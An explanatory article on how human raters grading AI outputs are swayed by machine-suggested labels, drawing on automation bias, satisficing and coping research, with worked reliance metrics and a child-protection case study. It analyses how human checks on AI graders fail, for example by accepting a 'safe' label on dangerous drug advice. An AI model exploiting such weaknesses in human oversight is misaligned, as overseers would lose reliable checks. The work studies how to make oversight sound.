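# Human raters' judgement when grading AI outputs: automation bias, satisficing and workflow effects

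## How do people grade AI outputs, and what are automation bias, satisficing and coping?

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters read, compare and grade what AI systems produce. Developers, researchers and outside testers use these grades to measure how good a system's answers are and how often they are dangerous. The same grades help train later systems and check machine graders, the AI models that now do much of the grading. Raters may be crowdworkers paid per task, contractors on longer engagements, or experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers.

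Raters increasingly see a machine's verdict, critique or confident answer while they grade. Three concepts, each from an older field, help explain how this affects their judgement. Automation bias, a term from research on pilots, means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, at the expense of other evidence. Satisficing, from economics, means stopping at an answer that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Coping strategies, from the study of public services, are the routines workers adopt to get through a workload, a rule or a tool that does not fit their task. A single bad grade can involve all three, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies. Warning raters that machines make mistakes, for example, will do little for a rater whose main problem is a quota.

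### One answer, from instructions to grade

In a hypothetical but typical case, a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, so it samples 2,000 conversations and sends them to raters with written guidelines. The guidelines define an answer as unsafe if following it could lead to serious physical harm. They also include worked examples and an instruction to look things up when in doubt. A rater passes a short qualifying test, opens the queue and reads a message from a woman asking which painkiller to buy for her father, who has a sore knee and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The chatbot's answer is friendly, well organised and 180 words long. It recommends rest and ice, then in the third paragraph ibuprofen twice a day with food, and ends by suggesting a doctor's visit if the pain lasts more than a week.

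Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the right grade is "unsafe". To reach that grade, the rater has to read to the third paragraph, know or suspect that the two drugs interact, look it up, and recognise that the interaction fits the guidelines' definition of harm. The reading alone takes 45 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute.

The company could have used another grading format. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This requires no absolute standard, but if both answers wrongly recommend ibuprofen, the vote records only which one the rater preferred. Analysts usually turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal strengths give a probability of one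 half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. A numerical scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, keeps more detail, but one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4. A choice between safe and unsafe yields a rate that managers can track from month to month, but it groups slightly careless answers with lethal ones. Fact-checking is the slowest format because the rater splits the answer into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. It is also the most likely to catch the ibuprofen error, since the rater must check a source for every claim.

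Organisers check a rater's grade against a gold label, the grade they treat as correct, which usually comes from careful or expert review (here, a pharmacist's). They often slip items with known gold labels into the queue to catch careless raters. Because experts are expensive, organisers ask several ordinary raters to grade most items and take a majority vote. If three raters each get an item right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. That gain depends entirely on independence. If all three err on the same items because they saw the same wrong suggestions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single rater.

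Where there is no gold label, organisers measure how often raters agree. Raw agreement overstates reliability, because raters who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time whatever they read. Chance-corrected statistics adjust for the agreement expected by chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at their usual rate without looking. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers unsafe and agree on 86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Only three of the ten answers each rater marked unsafe were the same. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do a similar job for larger groups. All of these statistics correct only for chance, so two raters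 who both accept a machine's suggestions without checking them will still agree almost perfectly, even where the suggestions are wrong.

Companies use human grades to compare versions of a model and to decide whether one is fit for release. Testing before release can change what the public gets. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers also train on grades. They use thousands of pairwise choices to build a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it, so the chatbot learns the errors that raters share. Human grades are also the usual standard for checking machine graders. If the humans could see the machine's verdict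 while they graded, that check partly compares the machine with itself.

### How a machine's opinion reaches the rater

The most obvious way for automation to influence a rater is through a suggested label, also called a pre-annotation. For example, the screen opens with "safe" already filled in, and the rater confirms or changes it. Organisers like this because confirming is quick.

The graded answer itself is an older source of influence on the rater, and no interface can remove it. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin reads a fluent paragraph on knee pain and learns from it that ibuprofen taken with food is a sensible choice. The rater is then relying on the answer for the knowledge needed to grade it. This matters most when the rater knows least about the subject, which is also when an evaluation most needs careful reading.

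In rater assistance, an AI model gives the rater a critique of the answer or evidence about it. For example, it might point out that the third paragraph recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, perhaps with a link to a drug reference. A note like this gives the rater something specific to check, which a verdict alone does not. But it also steers the rater's attention. If a critique complains at length about the answer's tone, the rater may assume that the rest has already been checked.

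A rater may also consult a chatbot privately, in another browser tab. The organisers have no record of this and may count the result as an independent human grade. If the rater's chatbot resembles the one under test, it may well repeat the same mistake about ibuprofen, and the rater will then see two sources that agree.

A blind rating is one that the rater gives before or without seeing any machine's verdict. Some machine influence remains, because the AI answer being graded can still persuade the rater, and the rater can still consult a chatbot in another tab. If some blind raters consult a chatbot, an experiment that compares them with assisted raters will understate the machine's influence.

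### Automation bias and the cockpit experiments

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happened to pilots' judgement as computers took over monitoring aircraft. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues used that term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The errors come in two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

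The cleanest measurement comes from a study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simple flight simulator. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a needle entered the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka's team told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

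Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The scoring was, if anything, lenient, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. These commission errors have no baseline for comparison, because the unaided students had no advice to follow.

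Yet the aid helped overall. The aided group responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and the unaided group to 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students got about 11 more right, and on the 12 where it failed, they got about 6 more wrong. If those rates per event held steady, the aid would stop improving the total once it failed on roughly one event in five. An average score can therefore improve even as people make more errors on the items the machine gets wrong. This is a problem for safety grading, because the human is there to catch those items.

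The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94 of the 100 events, but their average estimate was about 81%. About 94% of its directives were correct, but the students guessed about 82%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered those questions after the session, so we can't tell from the correlations whether this view of the aid or the errors came first.

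Professionals behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Their answers contradicted what they had done, which is a reason to be wary of asking raters whether they check. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

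Skitka tested whether working in pairs reduced errors among another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and found that the pairs made as many errors as those working alone. A prompt to "verify" beside each directive had no effect either. Students who learned about the two kinds of error in training followed fewer false directives, but still followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of these interventions helped students catch problems the machine had failed to flag.

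Skitka offered several explanations for automation bias, including that people prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, that they try less hard when they share a task (even with a computer), and that they defer to the machine as an authority. She also distinguished two ways a commission error can happen. A person may never look at the other evidence, or may look at it but discount it because they assume the machine is more reliable. Giving raters better access to evidence therefore helps only those who would believe it.

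Automation bias also occurs outside aviation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms from over-reliance on AI and autonomous systems that range from false legal accusations to death. But it is unclear how far Skitka's numbers carry over to grading AI outputs. Skitka's students could check infallible gauges at a glance. A rater has to read 180 words and consult a drug reference, which gives more reason to rely on the machine, but has no joystick task competing for attention, which gives less. The interface can also determine which type of error a rater makes. If a machine grader marks the warfarin answer "safe" and the rater goes along with it, that is an error of commission. If the software only highlights risky passages and highlights nothing, the same lapse is an error of omission. Since training reduced only commission errors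 in Skitka's study, the choice of interface might affect whether training helps.

### Satisficing

Satisficing, unlike automation bias, doesn't require a machine, and the idea is much older. As Herbert Simon explained in his 1978 Nobel lecture, classical economics assumed that a decision maker knows every option and its consequences and can compare them all on one scale. Real people have to search for their options, which takes effort. Simon proposed that they start with an aspiration, an idea of how good an option they ought to find, and take the first option that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

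Satisficing can still be reasonable. Simon pointed out that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might even be equivalent to the optimum once the effort of searching is counted. In grading, however, the rater and the organisers face different consequences. For a rater on piece rates, an extra minute on the warfarin answer is unpaid, and missing a drug interaction has no consequences for that rater unless the item happens to be a planted check.

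Simon's account of how he came to the problem fits rating work well. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, he watched two city agencies that ran playgrounds together argue over how much money should go to maintenance and how much to play supervision. They could not weigh one against the other because nobody could measure what either contributed to a good playground. Each agency instead pursued a smaller goal that it could see, green space for one and a place for supervised play for the other. Similarly, a rater who finds it hard to judge whether an answer could lead to serious harm may instead check whether it tells the user to see a doctor, which the warfarin answer does.

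The psychologist Jon Krosnick later applied satisficing to survey respondents, who, like raters, answer many questions that require thought and get little reward for thinking carefully. A careful respondent works out what the question means, searches memory, weighs what turns up and reports the result. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through these steps carelessly, with a partial search or a biased weighing. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the weighing and gives an answer that merely looks reasonable. Typical signs are taking the first acceptable option, giving a series of items the same score, answering "don't know", and agreeing with whatever the question asserts. The habit of agreeing is also relevant to automation bias, because it may lead a rater to accept a suggested label even without any particular respect for machines.

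### Coping

Satisficing describes a single decision, but a rater who makes several hundred decisions a day develops habits. The classic account of such habits is Lipsky's *Street-level Bureaucracy*, which is about teachers, police officers, social workers and public defenders. Lipsky argued that these workers are supposed to respond to each person individually but have too many cases to do so. They cope by using routines and simplifications, and by changing their idea of the job until it is one they can do. For example, a public defender who cannot take every case to trial chooses a few to try and settles the others as well as possible, and a teacher who cannot attend to every child draws satisfaction from the progress of those who get attention.

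Lipsky thought workers develop these private versions of the job mainly because of how the work is structured, and much less because of their upbringing or schooling. He also thought people hold on to them rigidly, and defend them as simply how the work gets done, because they relieve a real strain. On this view, hiring better people or lecturing the current ones will disappoint as long as the caseload stays the same. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) connects Simon's satisficing to Lipsky's routines and then to public servants who now work with algorithmic tools.

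Lipsky observed that specialists are relieved of concern for whatever falls outside their specialism, which applies almost directly to the warfarin case. If the company runs separate queues for safety and factual accuracy, the safety rater may come to see the job as spotting weapons, self-harm and abuse, and leave drug facts to the fact-checkers. The fact-checker confirms that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, which is true. Both raters have done a sensible job as they understand it, but neither has stopped the dangerous advice.

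The comparison has limits, because a rater never meets the user, has less discretion than a police officer, and can often leave more easily than a civil servant with a pension. Coping can also involve extra effort as well as cutting corners. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, reviewed the research and found that frontline workers often cope by "moving towards clients", that is, by working harder to help them under stressful conditions. A later review of 165 studies, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level*, adds another family of coping behaviours, in which workers deliberately involve clients in the service. A rater might similarly make an extra effort by spending ten unpaid minutes with a drug reference, or by bending a badly written rule so that a plainly dangerous answer gets the grade it deserves. Like cutting corners, this kind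 of coping makes the grades depart from the instructions.

### One wrong label, six explanations

Suppose the screen showing the warfarin conversation also displays a suggested label, "safe", and the rater accepts it after four seconds. At 240 words a minute, the rater could have read only sixteen words, so they didn't read the third paragraph. Why did they accept the label without reading it?

If this is automation bias, the rater relied on the label instead of reading the output because the label came from a machine. Researchers could test this by presenting the same label to other raters as a trainee's opinion and checking whether fewer of them accept it.

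A satisficing rater wants a grade that will be accepted, and uses the label to get one. Without the label, this rater would grade just as quickly, but the grades would be less predictable.

Coping can be invisible in any single item but shows up across the queue. With 400 conversations to finish by evening, the rater may have settled on a rule of confirming the chatty health questions and saving time for anything about weapons. The time spent on each item would then depend on its topic rather than its difficulty, and would change when the quota changed.

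Anchoring is the tendency of judgements to shift towards the first value a person sees. It fits this case poorly, because it usually describes people adjusting too little from that value, and a choice between two labels has no values in between. It is easier to see on a five-point scale, where a rater who would have given the answer a 1 sees a suggested 4 and settles on 3. A suggestion can influence even a rater who does not trust its source at all. In the classic demonstration, the number came from a wheel of fortune, and people's estimates still shifted towards it.

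In confirmation bias, the rater holds a belief before seeing the label. Snow uses a definition in which people look only for evidence that supports what they already think. A rater who has passed fifty harmless health answers in a row expects the next to be harmless too, notices the line about seeing a doctor, and moves on. This rater would have disputed an "unsafe" label, whereas a rater with only automation bias would have accepted that label too.

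Algorithm aversion, giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants, cannot explain the acceptance, because an averse rater would have rejected the label and been right on this item. It still belongs in the comparison because rejecting a label after four seconds involves no more reading than accepting it, and in a queue where 95% of the labels are right, routine rejection would produce far more wrong grades than routine acceptance. Aversion isn't rare either. Among the thirteen children's services practitioners Snow interviewed, ignoring the tool was more common than deferring to it.

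Several of these can be true of the same rater at once, and you can't tell from one click which ones are, or whether the rater was being unreasonable. If the machine grader is wrong about health questions once in a thousand times, a rater with 400 conversations to get through can reasonably spend the time elsewhere, even though the grade on the warfarin answer is still wrong.

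## How can biased deference be told from justified trust?

A rater who accepts almost every label from a machine grader may be careless, or the grader may be good. If the machine is right nine times in ten, even a perfect rater will agree with it nine times in ten. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that the same rate of agreement can go with very different accuracy. Suppose a machine is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person accepts seven of its answers. If those are the seven right ones, the person's accuracy is 100%. If the person accepts all three wrong answers and rejects three right ones, it is 40%. For someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy is *AM* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *M*), where *A* is the share of advice accepted and *M* is the machine's accuracy, which gives 58% in this example.

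To distinguish trust from bias, organisers need gold labels to know which labels raters accept, and blind ratings to know what those raters would have done without seeing those labels.

### A thousand outputs

Suppose a machine grader labels 1,000 outputs as safe or unsafe and gets 900 right. Raters working alone are right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is right. When they can see the machine's labels, they accept 95% of the correct ones and reject 30% of the wrong ones.

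| | Raters alone | Raters with labels | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 800 | 885 | 900 |
| Machine errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Right labels contradicted, out of 900 | 180 | 45 | 0 |
| Grades that agree with the machine | 740 | 925 | 1,000 |

Between the first two columns, the raters' accuracy rises from 80% to 88.5%, but the machine alone scores 90%, and the raters now catch 30 of its errors, down from 80. A manager who sees the higher accuracy may still call the labels a success. Agreement with the machine also rises, from 74% to 92.5%, which could look like growing confidence in a good tool.

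Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, use three measures that separate these effects:

- Accuracy = (right labels accepted + wrong labels rejected) / all labels
- Undercorrection = wrong labels accepted / all wrong labels
- Overcorrection = right labels rejected / all right labels

In the example, accuracy is 88.5%, undercorrection is 70% and overcorrection is 5%. The accuracy formula works because there are only two grades, so rejecting a wrong grade leaves only the right one. But on a five-point scale, a rater can reject a wrong 4 and replace it with an equally wrong 2.

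Review improves on the machine only if more than half of the rejections are right. These raters reject 75 labels, of which 30 are wrong and 45 are right, so their review leaves 15 fewer correct labels than the machine produced. A person who rejects more than twice as many labels as the machine gets wrong will be less accurate than the machine, even if they catch every error.

Undercorrection alone does not measure the harm the labels do, because raters make mistakes without them too. Working alone, these raters would have got 20 of the machine's 100 errors wrong. Over-reliance is the difference:

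Over-reliance = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same items without advice

Here it is 70% − 20%, or 50 percentage points. Many researchers skip the subtraction and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. This choice can reverse a conclusion. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters search results and quotations that an AI had gathered to help them check AI-written sentences. Where the AI's own verdict was wrong, these raters were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 38.5% for unaided raters on the same sentences. Without that baseline, the 36% would look like heavy over-reliance.

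### What a first judgement adds

Comparing two groups shows how many extra errors the labels cause, but not whether a particular rater had the right answer and gave it up. To find out, researchers ask for a grade, show the label, and let the rater revise. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on this procedure. Both exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because it is then impossible to tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

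- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose the raters in the example grade all 1,000 outputs alone, then see the machine's labels and finish with the same results as before. Suppose also that no rater changes a grade that matches the machine's label. The raters are wrong at first on 180 outputs where the machine is right, and they fix 135 of those grades, so RAIR is 75%. They are right at first on 80 outputs where the machine is wrong, and they keep 30 of those grades, so RSR is 37.5%. In the other 50 cases, wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, which medical researchers call a negative consultation.

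The rate of negative consultations depends heavily on the denominator. Fifty negative consultations are 5% of all the grades, but 62.5% of the 80 cases where one was possible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. About 7% of all the AI-assisted judgements were negative consultations, and the rate would be higher if it excluded cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. However, some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people do not always give the same estimate when they judge an image a second time.

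RAIR and RSR are most informative together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people gave up a wrong answer for good advice about 30% of the time and a right answer for bad advice about 28% of the time. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were about equally reluctant to switch whether the advice was good or bad. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, people gave up wrong answers 39% of the time and right answers 31% of the time, which is weak evidence that they had begun to tell good advice from bad.

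A single reliance score can hide the difference between biased deference and justified trust, because if a machine is usually right, simply following it more will raise the score. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports two measures separately. Explanations based on examples raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lowered relative self-reliance (RSR), so people accepted more good advice and more bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people's tendency to follow right and wrong advice increased by similar amounts, and they overrode wrong advice no more often than before.

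Asking raters for a first judgement before they see the suggested label changes the work. They have to read the output, and may then defend their first grade out of attachment to it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected a first judgement. Such studies may well underestimate how much a suggested label influences raters who see it from the start.

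### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

In the example, a rater working alone would disagree with the machine on 260 outputs, and the machine would be right on 180 of them, or 69%. A rater who knew only the two track records should therefore always accept the machine's label. This would produce 900 correct grades, 15 more than the raters get using their own judgement. By this standard they trust the machine too little, but 70 of their 115 mistakes come from accepting wrong labels, which suggests they trust it too much.

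Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identified this contradiction in the usual definitions and proposed a way to resolve it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the machine when the two disagree. They then compare the person with two ideal decision makers. The first always sides with the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right given everything on the screen. The second judges equally well but has to follow the machine as often as the real person does. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little. The gap between the second ideal and the real person, which they call discrimination loss, is the loss from relying in the wrong cases.

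In the example, the first ideal rater gets 980 outputs right, because the human and the machine are both wrong on the other 20. The real raters follow the machine in 185 of the 260 disagreements, or 71%, close to the ideal 69%. A perfect judge who had to follow it 185 times would get 975 right. The real raters get 95 fewer right than the ideal rater, five because they trust the machine too often and 90 because they trust it on the wrong outputs. The ceiling of 980 is generous, because it assumes that the screen always contains enough information to settle the disagreement. If the screen contains no useful clues, the best anyone can do is follow the machine.

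Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this did little harm compared with following it on the wrong questions. Telling such people to be more sceptical would not help much. In the 1,000-output example, a rater who responded to a warning by siding against the machine in a few more randomly chosen disagreements would be wrong in about 73% of them.

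### Two raters who saw the same label

Organisers without gold labels often rely on agreement between raters. Two blind raters who are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% of outputs (0.8² + 0.2²). An analyst can correctly infer from the 68% that each rater is 80% accurate.

Inferring accuracy from agreement fails once both raters see the machine's labels. Even if they never speak to each other, they agree on 90.5% of the outputs with right labels and 58% of those with wrong ones, or about 87% overall. An analyst who assumed that their errors were independent would infer an accuracy of 93% from that agreement, but the real figure is 88.5%. Both raters accept a wrong label 49% of the time, whereas two blind raters would both have made the same mistake 4% of the time. Beck and colleagues make the same objection to earlier studies that used agreement between raters as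 evidence that showing them suggested labels produces good data.

A majority vote makes the problem worse on the items that matter most, the ones the machine labelled wrongly. Three blind raters would reject about 90 of the machine's 100 errors by majority vote. Three raters who see the labels would reject about 22, fewer than the 30 that one such rater catches, because each is more likely than not to accept a wrong label. Overall accuracy still rises to 91.5%, because the vote removes nearly all the mistaken rejections of right labels.

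Organisers can measure the influence of a machine's labels by hiding them from some raters, chosen at random. In the example, raters agree with the machine 74% of the time when its labels are hidden and 92.5% of the time when they are shown, a rise of 18.5 points. Organisers can measure that rise without gold labels, but they need gold labels to find that seeing the machine's labels raises accuracy by 15 points where the machine is right and lowers it by 50 points where the machine is wrong. The people who set the gold labels must also work blind. If they see the machine's labels and accept its mistakes, those mistakes become part of the gold labels, and raters who catch them are marked wrong.

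Random assignment matters because raters and items vary for many other reasons. If organisers give the blind work to their best raters, or hide the label only on difficult outputs, they will mistake those differences for the label's effect. An old baseline can also mislead, because raters improve with practice. Jain and colleagues split their pool into ten separate groups, one of them unaided, and ran all ten at the same time. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third as raters gained practice. Had they compared assisted raters in the third round with unaided raters in the first, they would have credited the assistance with the gains from practice.

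The blind group also has to grade enough of the machine's errors. If both groups grade all 1,000 outputs once, the estimated 50-point loss has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the blind group grades a random 100 outputs, it will see only about ten machine errors and the margin grows to about 26 points. The true margins are wider still, since grades from one rater tend to resemble each other. (A blind sample can also help correct a reported rate of unsafe answers, which is a matter of workflow design.)

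### Separating the mechanisms

The blind group shows how strongly a label influences raters. To find out why it influences them, researchers have to change one feature of the label or the screen while keeping the label itself the same.

Researchers can test trust in machines by telling half the raters that a label came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person. Both groups should see the same stated accuracy, because otherwise raters who defer more to the AI may have good reason to think it more accurate. If raters still accept more wrong labels from the AI, they are giving it extra weight that its stated accuracy doesn't justify. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for this test. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts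 for about 18% of the variation.

A test for satisficing should vary the effort it takes to disagree. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and those participants made fewer corrections. Trust in machines can't easily explain the difference, because both groups saw the same suggestions. The result doesn't prove laziness either, since a person who suspects an error but can't find the right value may hesitate to call the suggestion wrong. A complementary test would make accepting a suggestion just as laborious, for instance by asking raters for the sentence in the output that supports it.

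To test for anchoring, researchers can show some raters the suggested grade before they form their own and others afterwards. On a numerical scale, researchers can measure how far raters move from their first grade towards the suggested one as the weight of advice, (final − first) / (advice − first). A rater who moves from 1 to 3 after seeing a suggested 4 has a weight of advice of 2/3. A high value doesn't prove bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on experts' final answers as their own first estimates, and interpreted this as anchoring. But they also note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational.

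Changing whether raters grade before or after seeing a suggested label is an imperfect test of anchoring, because raters who grade first also have to do the reading. If they accept fewer wrong labels, the extra effort may be the reason. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's recommendation with the question, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. The reanalysis found that their best achievable scores differed, so equal accuracy need not mean that they used the advice equally well. A suggested grade that raters know to be random would isolate anchoring better, because they would have no reason to trust it or to rely on it instead of doing the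 work themselves.

### When saving effort is rational

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback during the main task.

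When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no difference in these mazes, but in the hardest ones it reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions, because checking a route is much quicker than solving a large maze. Participants accepted even fewer wrong suggestions when routes were easier to check or correct answers earned higher pay. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a bonus, but they offered 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants, an expected gain of about 8 pence for the average person. The mazes also made checking unusually easy because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, whereas a mistake in a fluent paragraph about ibuprofen has no such obvious sign.

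The same reasoning applies to a rater's queue. If one label in ten is wrong and a two-minute check catches 80% of the errors, the rater spends 25 minutes checking for each error caught. Raters on piece rates aren't paid for those minutes, so accepting the labels without checking them can be rational for the rater even when the company would have paid for the time.

Deference may even be rational for the company, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose accepting a wrong label does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, ignoring the raters' time. In the 1,000-output example, total harm is 100*k* if the company uses the machine alone, 70*k* + 45 if raters see the labels, and 20*k* + 180 if they grade blind. The machine alone does the least harm when *k* is below 1.5, and raters who see the labels do the least when it is between 1.5 and 2.7. Above 2.7, blind raters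 do the least harm, although they get 85 fewer outputs right than raters who see the labels. *k* is far above 2.7 if the wrong label is "safe" on an answer that could cause a fatal bleed.

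## What do professionals do when given an algorithm's score?

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little at stake. Professionals who work with an algorithm's score know their field and may have to answer for a mistake, so they might check the score more carefully. Child protection is a useful example because researchers have interviewed staff, recorded their meetings and, thanks to a software fault, seen what they did with wrong scores.

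In the United States, people who suspect a child is in danger at home can call a hotline. Social workers then decide, often within minutes, whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator, or to screen it out. Some counties give these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from government records about the family.

### What practitioners say they do

Snow interviewed thirteen practitioners in children's services who worked with three tools, one American and two British. Nine were "artificing", her word for combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it (two people fitted two descriptions each). One of the nine said they would go back through a case they had decided not to pursue if the tool gave it a score of 20. Another knew that her tool's data were out of date, so she used it to pick out children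 who might need help and gave partner organisations two weeks to bring newer information to a meeting.

Snow found five conditions that tended to distinguish people who combined the tool with their own judgement from people who ignored it:

- They understood what data the tool used and what it predicted.
- They accepted that human judgement has flaws.
- They thought the tool helped them do a better job.
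- They had a chance to suggest changes to it.
- It mostly confirmed what they already expected.

People who ignored the tool tended to report the opposite. One said she had "no clue" how it produced a score. Another had gone to a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. People with the same tool and training differed widely in how well they understood it, so training did not explain the difference.

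The last condition is a poor reason to use a tool, and Snow describes it as a form of confirmation bias. She found other biases when she asked participants about invented cases. In one, the tool rates a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but the previous week the team had closed an almost identical case in which someone was abusing the child. Several participants said the earlier case would make them more cautious about the boy's. Seven of the nine artificers showed some bias of this sort, although Snow concedes that some of them may have been learning sensibly from experience.

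These interviews are weak evidence about behaviour. Two of the four sites weren't yet using their tool in everyday work, so people there were describing what they thought they would do. Snow also counted anyone willing to reconsider a decision as artificing, but that willingness doesn't show that they reconsider the right decisions. The one person who deferred to the tool contradicted her own earlier account. She had said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision, but when Snow asked her to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects this reflected caution more than trust in the tool. Snow found nobody who had dropped a case against their own judgement because of a low score, which would be a clearer example of automation bias.

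### Wrong scores at a hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its screening tool in August 2016. For each child in a family, the tool estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk of another report to the hotline. The worker sees the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

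For more than a year, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores without parts of the family's history. Most scores were still correct or close to it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with both the score shown and the score that should have been shown.

The workers used the tool. They screened in 58% of reports whose correct score called for a flag before the county introduced it, and 71% afterwards. But they sometimes overrode it, screening in 66% of the reports that showed a flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at handling scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

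The result shows that the workers used other information, but not that they recognised a wrong score when they saw one. They had the hotline call and the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who never looked at the score would also have been more worried about a family with a long history than about one without. The 57% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Workers screened in about 45% of all reports, so the higher rate may mean that the mistaken flags added some needless investigations, or that these families looked riskier than average.

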